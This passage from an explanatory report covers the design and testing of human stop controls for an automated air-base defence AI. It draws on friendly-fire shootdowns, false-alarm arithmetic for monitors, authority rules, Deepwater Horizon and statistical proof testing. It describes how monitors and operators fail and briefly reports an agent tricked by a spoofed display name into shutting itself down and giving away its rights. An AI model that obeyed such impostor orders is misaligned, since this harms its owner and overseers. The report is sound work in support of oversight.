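An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The pilot's father, an Air Force veteran, said he did not want punitive action and did not hold the young men responsible, according to a Washington Post article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Punishment also affects later crews. If officers expect a reprimand both for failing to stop a mistaken shot and for stopping a correct one, they protect themselves best by following the drill, even when they doubt the track.

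People easily came to over-trust the system because it was usually right. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 9 enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, which it called a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friends to enemies. The batteries engaged all nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. That is about one mistake per 20,000 coalition flights, which would look excellent in almost any test, but 2 of the 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

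### What watching does to people

After the war, the general in charge of Army air-defence training asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very poor at watching a machine that nearly always works. When something goes wrong, they notice it later and take longer to act than people who have been doing the job themselves. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He had described most of these problems in a 1992 working paper, eleven years before the shootdowns.

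Skills also fade. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had weakened.

Sometimes people get the information and still don't act. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, though nobody died (Defense-Aerospace, *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, 2025). *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes a call over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us", after which word of possible friendly fire spread but no orders followed. Investigators found that the officer responsible did not order a halt for almost five minutes after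 the first report of the engagement. They blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

The air base's time budget allows 8 seconds to judge and 1 second to press the off switch. Those times are for an operator who has practiced making the decision and knows that pressing the switch is allowed.

### Why most alarms are false

An obvious remedy is a monitor, a separate program that checks the AI's decisions and flags suspicious ones. Suppose 1 decision in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor flags 90% of bad decisions and 2% of good ones. In 100,000 decisions the result is:

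| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good decisions | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flags (4.3%) mark bad decisions. An operator who examines every flag finds 22 good decisions for each bad one, and will probably stop examining them carefully after a few weeks.

Making the monitor more sensitive hardly helps, because even if it caught every bad decision, only 4.8% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false flag rate from 2% to 0.2% raises the share of correct flags to 31%. Requiring two monitors to agree also helps. If each has a 2% false flag rate and misses 10 bad decisions in 100, and their mistakes are independent, two flags in three are correct, but the pair misses 19 bad decisions in 100. Two monitors that read the same radar will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real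 gain would be smaller.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 depends on how many drones and friendly aircraft are flying as much as on the AI. Suppose the base handles 10,000 friendly flights a month and the AI mistakes one of them for a drone. About 1 launch decision in 1,000 is bad if 1,000 drones also come that month, but half are bad if only one drone comes. In the one-drone month, the same monitor's flags are right 98% of the time, and about one in eleven of the decisions it does not flag is bad.

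A crew in a quiet month should therefore doubt every launch decision, flagged or not. It gets only about two a month, few enough for the base to sound an alarm for each. The base could reasonably go further and require a person to approve every launch in quiet months. It stays in supervised mode because, if launches needed approval, an operator who had dozed off would let a real drone through. A base that sees many helicopters and almost no drones should probably require approval.

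### Signals that justify suspicion

Disagreement between sensors is among the most useful signals, provided the sensors fail for different reasons. If the radar track suggests a small drone but a camera shows a rotor and a tail boom, at least one of them is wrong. Missing evidence is a weaker signal. The Tornado's silence was treated as a sign that it was hostile, although a broken transmitter and an enemy missile both produce silence.

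A conflict between the system's decision and the wider situation can also be a sign of a bad decision. For example, an aircraft descending along a published return route at the expected height is more likely to be a friendly aircraft with a fault than an enemy aircraft that happens to fly the same way.

Unfamiliar inputs are a reason for suspicion because a trained model can be badly wrong on them with no visible sign. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany. At the air base, the first snow or a visiting helicopter of a new type could cause the same problem. A monitor can measure how far a track is from the training examples, but it will also flag many unusual tracks that are harmless.

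An unusual number of flagged decisions can reveal a fault that no single decision would. If thirty drones appear together, a healthy system should produce about 0.6 false flags, and four or more would occur by chance in about 3 raids in 1,000. If a fault makes one decision in five bad, four or more flags appear 87% of the time. This calculation treats the flags as independent, but bad weather could trip several at once. Still, the count is available as soon as the decisions appear, while examining thirty tracks takes minutes.

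The model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for any of these. ARI warns that a targeting model in unfamiliar surroundings will produce confident but wrong outputs. The figure can be misleading even when the inputs are familiar. Suppose the supplier tested the AI on equal numbers of drones and friendly aircraft, and 99 of every 100 tracks it rated "99% drone" were drones. That rating therefore multiplies the odds of a drone by 99. If there is one drone for every 10,000 friendly flights, the odds become 99 to 10,000, so a track rated "99%" has about a 1% chance of being a drone. Operators will not do this calculation, so the display should either correct the figure for local traffic or leave it out.

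### What the operator should see

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, and expected this to require new displays, software and training. The two shootdowns suggest that the displays should show the evidence for a classification and the effect of an order. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the classification "anti-radiation missile" but not how little evidence supported it. The officer in the second case could not see what his own order would do.

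At the air base, each launch decision appears on the screen like this, 6 seconds into the hold window:

| The operator's question | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| What is it about to do? | Launch one interceptor at track 14, 3.6 km north-east |
| Why? | Speed 40 m/s, small radar echo, no identification reply. Camera: no view, cloud |
| How long is left? | 14 seconds to launch, 31 seconds until the interceptor can no longer turn away |
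| What will a stop do? | BLOCK cancels this launch. OFF SWITCH ends all AI launches, turns back interceptors in the air and leaves manual firing on |

The second row comes straight from the sensors and lists both what is present and what is missing. An explanation written by the AI would be easier to read, but it would come from the system under suspicion. The last row changes with the situation. In either raid setting, it warns that interceptors without a radio link will keep going. If someone is about to restore the AI's authority, it shows how many launches could follow.

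Operators need to take all of this in at a glance. Five lines of evidence for each of thirty tracks would be too much to read in a raid, so the screen instead shows a map with the flagged tracks marked, the number of flags beside the number expected, and the time to the next launch.

### Making a pause cheap

An operator should pause a decision when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the decision is bad, H is the harm a pause would prevent, and C is the cost of pausing a good decision. For a flag that is real 4.3% of the time, a pause is worthwhile only if H is more than 22 times C. Designers can improve the monitor to raise p, but they can often lower C more easily.

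The air base has 5 seconds to spare, so it can pause that long on a flagged track and still have time for a second shot. Assuming the distribution of stop times used for the time budget, the longer window cuts the share of stops that come after launch from 32% to 13%.

A 10-second pause adds much more risk because it leaves time for only one shot instead of two. If each interceptor hits 80% of the time, a needless pause raises a real drone's chance of getting through from 4% to 20%. That added risk is often still worth accepting when the target might be a helicopter with people on board.

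The base therefore automatically adds 5 seconds to the window for any track the monitor flags in the normal setting, and gives operators a pause key that extends the window to 30 seconds for one track. After that the launch goes ahead unless somebody blocks it, so nobody has to remember to release the pause. The gate times the window, which the monitor can lengthen but never shorten. The off switch is under a cover and away from the pause key, so that an operator reaching for the pause key doesn't shut down the whole defence.

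For many civilian systems, such as an agent about to delete a database, C is close to zero, so almost any doubt justifies a pause. But if a team has to file a report and apologise to three managers after each pause, C is high, even though no engineer designed it to be.

### Training people to doubt

Hawley criticised Patriot training before the war for rewarding rote drills. Crews qualified by carrying out procedures correctly, and few exercises made them decide whether the system was wrong. He recommends training on hard cases, so that crews learn to judge accurately when to trust the machine. Operators can also trust the system too little, and one who distrusts everything will intervene so often in a mass attack that the defence fails.

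The Army changed its courses so that trainees now face incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But according to Hawley, training had not become much longer, soldiers still moved on before they were proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests when events did not follow the script.

The air base's crew needs practice mainly because bad decisions are rare. At one a month, with 14 people sharing the watches, each person would be on duty for two or three a year. The base therefore plants one false target in each shift, usually a simulated friendly aircraft that the display labels as a drone. The gate checks each target's position against the radar, which has no echo where the false target appears, so no interceptor can launch at it. As soon as the operator responds or time runs out, the screen shows that the target was a test and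 how long the response took.

The planted tracks give each person about 200 chances a year to catch a bad decision, but operators may come to assume that any odd track is a test. The rule is to treat every odd track as real, and the planted tracks stop whenever a real threat appears. Supervisors use the results to improve the display and the training. If the results affected promotions, operators would soon learn to block every track that looked slightly odd.

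Drills should also cover the failure on the Gettysburg. In one exercise, the control tower reports only that an aircraft is in trouble, and the crew must press the off switch before knowing which track is involved.

### The air base's crew

Adding a second operator reduces missed decisions by less than multiplying the two miss rates would imply, because both operators can miss a decision for the same reason. If each operator misses 20% of bad decisions and the misses are independent, both will miss 4% of them. If half of each operator's misses come from a shared cause, such as a wrong label on identical screens, both will miss about 11%.

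One of the base's two operators therefore watches the AI's decisions, while the other watches plain radar tracks, flight plans and the control tower's messages, and does not see the AI's labels until a launch decision appears. Each has an off switch within reach, and either switch interrupts the gate's enable lines. A third person rests nearby, and the three rotate every half hour so that nobody watches for more than an hour at a stretch. These times are a starting point, and the planted targets will show whether attention drops sooner.

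In a raid, the third person takes a third console. If the crew has to fire by hand, three people can launch 15 interceptors instead of 5 against thirty drones detected at 4 km. The simple automatic controller is still needed for the rest.

Keeping three people on duty around the clock takes 504 hours of work a week, or 14 people at 36 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. Even this crew would be a weak last defence for friendly aircraft. If there were twelve bad decisions a year and the crew missed 11% of them, more than one would get through, so the no-fire zones and identification checks have to catch most bad decisions before a person is needed.

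## Who may order a stop, and what the rules require

The two operators on duty at the air base each have an off switch within reach, but they will hesitate if they are unsure whether they may use it. Before the shift starts, the base has to decide who may turn the AI off and who may turn it back on.

### Who may press the switch

The simplest rule lets anyone present stop the machine, as on an escalator. Railways once gave this power to almost all their staff. An 1898 London rule book that Perez consulted required drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others to carry detonators. These were small charges, clipped to a rail, that exploded when a wheel passed over them. A driver who heard one had to stop, whatever he thought of the reason.

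Passengers on today's trains have less power. Pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to a platform where people can get off safely. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm but saw little or no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. When a request to stop goes to another person for a decision, the system has to show that the request arrived.

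Letting anyone order a stop also invites misuse, though a railway can tolerate the delays. One British rail operator counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

Stopping a machine can be dangerous if the person stopping it doesn't know what depends on it. In July 2013 a locomotive caught fire on an oil train parked for the night above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed, but the locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

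California's rule for oil refineries, which followed a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant, lets any employee recommend a shutdown and gives the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. The same arrangement suits the air base, because a mechanic outside or a controller in the tower may recognise a helicopter before the crew does, but neither can see whether drones are also on the way.

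For a software agent that takes orders by message, "anyone present" could mean anyone on the internet. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

The base could instead require a commander's permission, but that would take too long. If an operator needed 10 seconds to reach an officer and get an answer, then under the distribution of stop times assumed earlier, the share of stops that come after launch would rise from 32% to 94%, and the share too late to divert the interceptor would rise from 1.2% to 9%. A commander can also have the power to order a stop, because that doesn't delay the operators.

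### When the supplier wants a switch

A supplier may learn of a fault before the crew does. If another customer's system mistakes a new type of helicopter for a drone, the supplier could switch off every copy at once. But the supplier could also do this by mistake or in a contract dispute, and so could an attacker who broke into its network.

US policy now favours the user. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers any AI system that national security staff depend on for their missions. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change such a system without the federal government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Any waiver can last at most a year.

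The memorandum followed a dispute over limits on use. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon then took coercive action against the company. A limit on use differs from an off switch, but the memorandum's ban on any power to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system seems to cover both.

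The ban is sensible for an air defence system, and it allows a supplier's switch that the government has approved. But it does not guarantee that the user has a switch. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and a supplier could probably meet that definition by updating the software a week after a problem appears.

### When a government orders the stop

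A government usually stops a whole type of system, and it needs evidence that other people will accept. When the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's Claude models in June 2026, it cited a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do similar things. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The government never published the order or its legal basis. Anthropic restored access in stages after training a filter that blocked the method.

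Courts can also cancel a government's stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced it with another order that had much the same effect. Deepwater permits fell by about 71%, according to a study that Perez cites. A government that stops every copy of an AI system will face the same objection, though it is weaker when the copies are identical.

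### Who may restart

Stopping the AI should usually require less authority than restarting it, because an operator has only seconds to stop it and needs only to doubt it. Restarting requires a reason to trust the AI again, and there is generally more time to find one.

Aviation regulators already work this way. After the second of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, Europe the next day and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the day after. None of them waited for a finding of cause. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. It had also grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents in January 2013, and each aircraft could return to service once its operator had modified the battery system by an approved method.

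Neither return depended on finishing the accident investigation. The FAA wanted proof that the risk was gone, and people can sometimes prove that before they can fully explain the accident. This proof is harder to get for AI systems, because retraining a model to fix one error may introduce others. A fix outside the model, such as a new no-fire zone in the gate, is much easier to check.

### The case against easy stopping in combat

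In combat, an operator who can stop the AI without permission can also leave the base without its automatic defence, even though the commander is responsible for the base's survival. The operator may be frightened or mistaken, and an enemy may try to provoke a stop. If restarting the AI requires a senior officer and a written report, the attack will be over before the defence is running again.

Similarly, the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon that never fires would not satisfy it.

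Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 puts more weight on speed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo speeds up approvals but does not change the rules on operational use. If operators had to sign an explanation for every stop, though, they would stop less often and more slowly.

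These are good reasons to make restarting quicker in a raid, and weaker reasons to make stopping harder. Suppose a stop has left the AI off when a neighbouring base warns that thirty drones are coming. Three people firing by hand can launch 15 interceptors, so 15 drones get through. A healthy AI could launch at all thirty. Assume that a faulty one would do no better than the crew against the drones and would also shoot down a helicopter. If losing the helicopter is 20 times as bad as letting one drone through, restarting is better when

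15 × (1 − q) > 20 × q

where q is the chance that the AI is faulty. That holds for any q below 43%. If the helicopter counts as 100 times as bad, the limit falls to 13%. Against a single drone, the crew can fire by hand and restarting gains almost nothing, so even a small doubt is a reason to wait.

The fastest useful evidence may therefore be unrelated to the AI. If the control tower confirms that no friendly aircraft are flying, a faulty AI cannot hit a friendly helicopter in flight.

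### What the military rules say

The Department of Defense directive, in force since January 2023, covers how to build a way to stop in more detail than who may use it. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Its controls must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This in effect limits how long the whole stop chain can take, but the directive gives no figure or method for calculating one.

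It also does not say who has to approve a stop or a restart. Most autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. Like the 2012 version, the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend staffed installations, so the air base's defence would qualify. Under this exemption, a weapon must have an off switch to skip senior review, but the exemption depends on a written determination of how the military intends to use the weapon and does not require a particular stop time. The directive also does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon, so it does not apply to the base's parts-ordering agent.

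NSPM-11's 90-day deadline for a new version passed on 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. The order calls for the new version to ensure AI systems respect the chain of command, but it does not mention an operator's ability to stop a weapon. That omission matters more since the April 2026 targeting doctrine, under which AI is expected to start some actions while people monitor them.

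Congress may write the requirement into law. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require a way to intervene or end an action and a fail-safe way to return to manual control. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill requires human judgment without detailing what that would look like. In mid-November Congress still had to agree on a single bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

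Existing guidance does not always reach the people who build the systems. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A stop order depends on such monitoring. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty. But the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

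### What the civilian rules say

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a way to stop it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must have people oversee it and must suspend its use if there is reason to think it poses a risk. Perez notes that the Act does not specify who may order a stop, on what evidence, or when the system may run again. The Act also exempts military systems, so it would not bind the air base.

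The EU's rules for trading firms are more exact because regulators wrote them for one kind of machine and one kind of harm. They cover both cancelling orders and restarting. South Korean law provides for an emergency shutdown of "intelligent information services", but only when a government agency requests it.

No American law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system, according to Perez. An executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress in July 2026 but had not become law when Perez wrote in October. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. The risk framework published by NIST, the US standards agency, covers deactivating AI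 systems, but it is voluntary.

American agencies can still use older powers. California suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless taxis three weeks after the San Francisco crash. When the federal road-safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature in December 2023, the remedy was a software update that added alerts and restrictions while every car stayed on the road. These powers work best after a visible accident, when the agency has evidence and time. Perez thinks courts and agencies are least able to deal with harms that unfold faster than those institutions can act.

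### Perez's case that the problem is legal

Perez argues that stopping a system is a practice that institutions have to organise, and that a switch is only a device. He divides the practice into four questions: what it is physically possible to stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. Engineering answers the first, and the law should settle the others. With AI agents, he argues, one organisation may have the legal authority to stop a system but not the technical means, while another may see the danger but have neither. He gives the example of an agent that lets an oven overheat when the only person at home is a child with no account.

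His finding that AI systems went unstopped in about 80% of 1,213 incidents is based on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from competing companies separately classified about 1,400 incidents under a protocol fixed in advance, and he kept 1,213 for analysis. The models recorded what had stopped each system and who had stopped it. If nothing had stopped it, they assessed whether a stop had been possible and what was missing.

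With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, people usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and software agents, they mostly lacked a way to stop the system. Stops were more common for more autonomous systems, though Perez treats this only as an early sign.

Fixing the protocol first makes it harder to adjust the categories until the result fits, and using models from two companies catches some of the mistakes that one model would make alone. But the models may share biases, so they can agree and still be wrong. This matters most when judging whether somebody could have stopped the system, because that is a guess about something that did not happen.

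The 80% figure is also not the failure rate of off switches, because a database of harms leaves out most of the stops that worked in time. Suppose AI systems go wrong 100 times and people stop 60 of them before any harm. The other 40 reach the database, and people eventually stop 8 of those. The database shows no stop in 32 of its 40 incidents, or 80%, although only 32% of all the faults went unstopped.

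His survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam is easier to check because it relies on published texts. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume. He adds that no leading AI developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

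### The engineering reply

An engineer could answer that Perez's own data support the opposite conclusion for the systems that most need an off switch, because legal authority would not have given a robot or an agent the means of stopping that it lacked. Perez also accepts that no rule can shorten a train's braking distance, and that people can halt an agent through the ordinary software around the model, by cancelling a password or cutting a connection.

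His best response is that the technical means may be missing because no law requires them. Companies have little reason to pay for a switch that customers do not ask for and regulators do not inspect. He cites a review of 30 deployed AI agents, which found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of them and almost nothing from most developers about stop features. Much of his proposed reform would therefore make the engineering a legal duty, by requiring a working means of stopping at each place where someone could halt an agent, with backups for when a stop fails. He would also give public authorities emergency power over the underlying infrastructure, and give regulators and independent evaluators access to the evidence that a stop depends on.

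Whether it is harder to settle who may order a stop or to build the means of stopping depends on the system. At the air base, a commander could write the rules on authority in an afternoon, while the gate, the radio link and the manual consoles need years of design and testing. When an agent works through a dozen companies' services, each company may be able to cut it off in seconds, but nobody can make all of them do so.

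### The air base's rules

| Action | Who may do it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a stop | Anyone on the base, the control tower, the supplier | Nothing; a direct line rings in the control room |
| Press the off switch | Any member of the crew, or the duty commander | Doubt about the system; no permission |
| Restart on a quiet day | The duty commander and one operator together | Proof that the suspect track really was a drone, or a fix for the fault that someone has tested |
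| Restart in a raid | The senior crew member and one other together | The tower's word that no friendly aircraft are flying, or agreement that staying off is worse |

The reset control needs two keys, so nobody can restart the system alone. Turning them takes a few seconds, and the crew can spare that time in a raid only if both people already know the rule. Whoever takes a call on the direct line tells the caller what the crew did, so the caller knows whether to keep trying.

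The supplier has no remote connection to the system. Its contract requires it to report within an hour, at any time of day, any fault it finds in another customer's copy. The crew then decides what to do. The one-hour deadline is a compromise, because a shorter one would produce more warnings about faults that turn out to be harmless.

Nobody may order an operator not to press the switch, and the base does not punish a stop made in good faith. Without that protection from punishment, the operator becomes what some legal scholars call a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for a machine without really controlling it. A commander who thinks an operator stops the system too readily can take that operator off the shift and record the reason.

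## Testing the switch and judging whether it is good enough

The air base has designed a gate, a lease, a crew and a set of rules, but nobody has yet shown that pressing the switch stops the AI. A switch that people press only twice a year can be broken for months before anyone finds out.

### The emergency controls on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from a well beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, and the explosions and fire killed 11 people. The rig's blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves and blades on the seabed, was meant to close the well. As a last resort, one pair of blades could cut the drill pipe and seal the well. The crew could trigger these blades with an emergency disconnect button, which would also release the rig from the well. An automatic shut-off, the "deadman", would trigger them if the preventer lost power,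 communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig.

Neither control sealed the well. The first explosions came at about 9:49 p.m., and a crew member pressed the disconnect button between 9:52 and 9:56, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014). Engineering Services' *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), a technical study for the board, concludes that the button did nothing because the explosions and fire had already cut the link to the seabed.

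Losing the link should have triggered the deadman, which had two control pods, either of which could close the blades. In the blue pod, faulty wiring had drained a battery and disabled the pod. In the yellow pod, a valve's two magnetic coils were wired to work against each other, which would normally have kept the valve shut. The board thinks the yellow pod worked anyway, because another flat battery disabled one coil and let the other open the valve. The blades then closed, but the pipe had bent off-centre and they only pierced it. The crew had sealed the well minutes earlier with a different part of the preventer, and the damaged pipe let the oil flow again. Other investigators have explained the sequence differently, but tests after the accident found wiring faults in both pods.

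Earlier tests had missed these faults. The crew regularly closed and reopened the blades, but did so using a low-pressure circuit meant for everyday drilling. The emergency circuit had its own electronics and contained the miswired valve. Neither US regulations nor industry guidance required testing the deadman, and Engineering Services found no evidence that anyone had tested it before lowering the preventer to this well. The crew could not check the batteries from the rig. The manufacturer sold an optional voltage monitor, but this rig did not have one, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Blowout Preventer System* (2012). A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that with a deadman "the only (and first) indication of unavailability is failure to operate when needed".

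Even a test of the whole deadman could have missed the faults. The deadman had four redundant subsystems, two in each pod, and would pass even if three had failed. US rules have required deadman tests since the accident, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board pointed out in 2014 that the industry's recommended procedure still had this weakness. The manufacturer's factory procedure tests each subsystem separately, and the board concluded that neither pod could have passed it.

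The board had found a similar problem after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Technicians tested a high-level alarm every six months by pushing its float up with a metal rod, which hid a defect in the float. Raising the liquid level would have revealed it.

A proof test, a periodic full test that reveals hidden faults, should therefore start with the real trigger and end by checking what the machinery does. At the air base, someone presses the actual switch while the launcher is disarmed, and an instrument on the firing circuit shows whether an order from the AI can still get through. The gate and the relay can each block a launch, so a technician bypasses one while testing the other; otherwise a working relay would hide a failed gate. The technician also cuts each enable line separately, and the console sounds an alarm until every bypass has been removed.

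### How often to test

Engineers call the chance that a safety system won't work when needed its probability of failure on demand. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, gives formulas for it, and Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the simplest ones. Suppose hidden dangerous faults occur at a rate of λ per hour, and a test every T hours finds and repairs them. A fault is about equally likely to occur at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average chance of failure is then about

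λT ÷ 2

If the rate of hidden faults, λ, is 0.00001 per hour, a hidden fault occurs about once in 11 years. The average chance that the switch fails when needed is then 0.36% with monthly tests (every 720 hours) and 4.4% with yearly tests.

If either of two channels can stop the system and their faults are independent, the chance that both have failed is about (λT)² ÷ 3. Faults that disable both channels add βλT ÷ 2, where β is their share of all faults, because they act like faults in a single channel. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the standard's fuller formula, which has the same term for shared faults plus an allowance for repair time.

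| Time between tests | One channel | Two independent channels | Two channels, 10% of faults shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.08% | 0.0001% | 0.009% |
| One month | 0.36% | 0.002% | 0.04% |
| One year | 4.4% | 0.26% | 0.65% |

With monthly tests, if one fault in ten affects both members of the pair, the pair is about 20 times more likely to fail than if all their faults were independent. Nearly all of the remaining risk then comes from the shared faults.

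The 10% figure is reasonable and may be low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) draws on about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and suggests shares of 11 to 20%, depending on the equipment. Engineers had usually assumed 5 to 7%. At 20%, the monthly figure for two channels would be about 0.07%.

The formulas also assume that the test finds every fault. Suppose it misses one fault in ten because it never exercises some part, and only an overhaul every ten years finds the missed faults. A single channel tested monthly then has about a 4.7% chance of failure instead of 0.36%, which is worse than with a perfect test once a year. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had this problem because its frequent tests checked the wrong circuit.

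The air base tests both channels monthly. Weekly tests would cut the chance of failure from 0.04% to about 0.01%, but roughly 1.2% of stops come too late to divert an interceptor because the crew is slow. The base would do better to spend the extra hours on drills.

### How many trials a claim needs

The formulas cover parts that break or wear out, but not design mistakes, which are present from the first day and in every copy. For software, standards such as IEC 61508 recommend statistical testing, according to *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022). Testers run the system many times and calculate which failure rates the results rule out.

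If a switch fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the base wants to claim that its switch fails less than 1% of the time. It needs enough trials that a switch failing 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

If the switch works in 299 stops without a failure, that supports a claim of a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Jose (2023) gives the same formula for quality control in factories, where 59 good samples support a claim of 95% reliability. The number of clean trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so a claim of "less than 0.1%" takes about 3,000, and the 0.04% calculated for the base's two channels takes about 7,500. A machine pressing the switch once a minute could do 7,500 trials in just over five days, but a human crew could not.

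A single failure raises the number of trials needed from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. Before they start, testers have to choose the number of trials and the number of failures they will allow. If they add trials after each failure until the total looks good enough, the result no longer has 95% confidence. If they repair the switch after a failure, they have changed it and should normally start counting again.

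A good switch can also fail the test. A switch with a 0.5% failure rate, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends allowing for this when choosing the number of trials. With 2,000 trials and up to 12 permitted failures, the same switch would pass about 80% of the time, and one with a 1% failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time.

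All this assumes that the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies how doubt about that assumption affects an assessor's confidence. Failures often cluster, for example because the first one corrupts the software's memory or because bad conditions last for a while. In some of the paper's cases, a spotless record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, presumably because scattered failures are some evidence that the trials are independent. Suppose the base does its 299 presses in 30 sessions, and presses in the same session tend to succeed or fail together. The presses are then worth about 30 trials, which support only the claim that the switch fails less than 10% of the time.

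### Why easy trials do not count

A series of trials without a failure is evidence only about the conditions tested. Suppose the base's switch fails 0.1% of the time on quiet days but 20% of the time during a raid with jamming, and one real stop in ten happens during such a raid. The switch then fails about 2% of the time overall, twice the permitted rate. If all 299 trials take place on quiet days, it still has about a three in four chance of passing.

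The blowout preventer's makers and buyers had evidence of this problem years before the accident. A 2002 study for the regulator found that five of seven preventers had cut pipe successfully in workshop tests. After the study allowed for the pressure at working depth, only three of six did. The workshop tests also kept the pipe straight and free to fall away, whereas the pipe in the accident was bent. A committee of the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council reviewed the study and recommended that impartial testers try such equipment under the most demanding conditions of a real emergency.

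Kroll and Berzins argue that AI systems necessarily perform worse in the field than in testing, because no set of test data covers everything that can happen. This is less of a problem for the gate, since engineers can check all its inputs, but the crew may be good at recognising the AI's mistakes in drills and still miss a new kind.

The base should therefore divide its trials among conditions according to how often it expects to need the switch in each, and run extra trials in the worst conditions. It should report the extra trials separately, because including them in the total would make the switch look worse than it is on an ordinary day, and leaving them out would hide how the switch performs in a raid.

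### The air base's test plan

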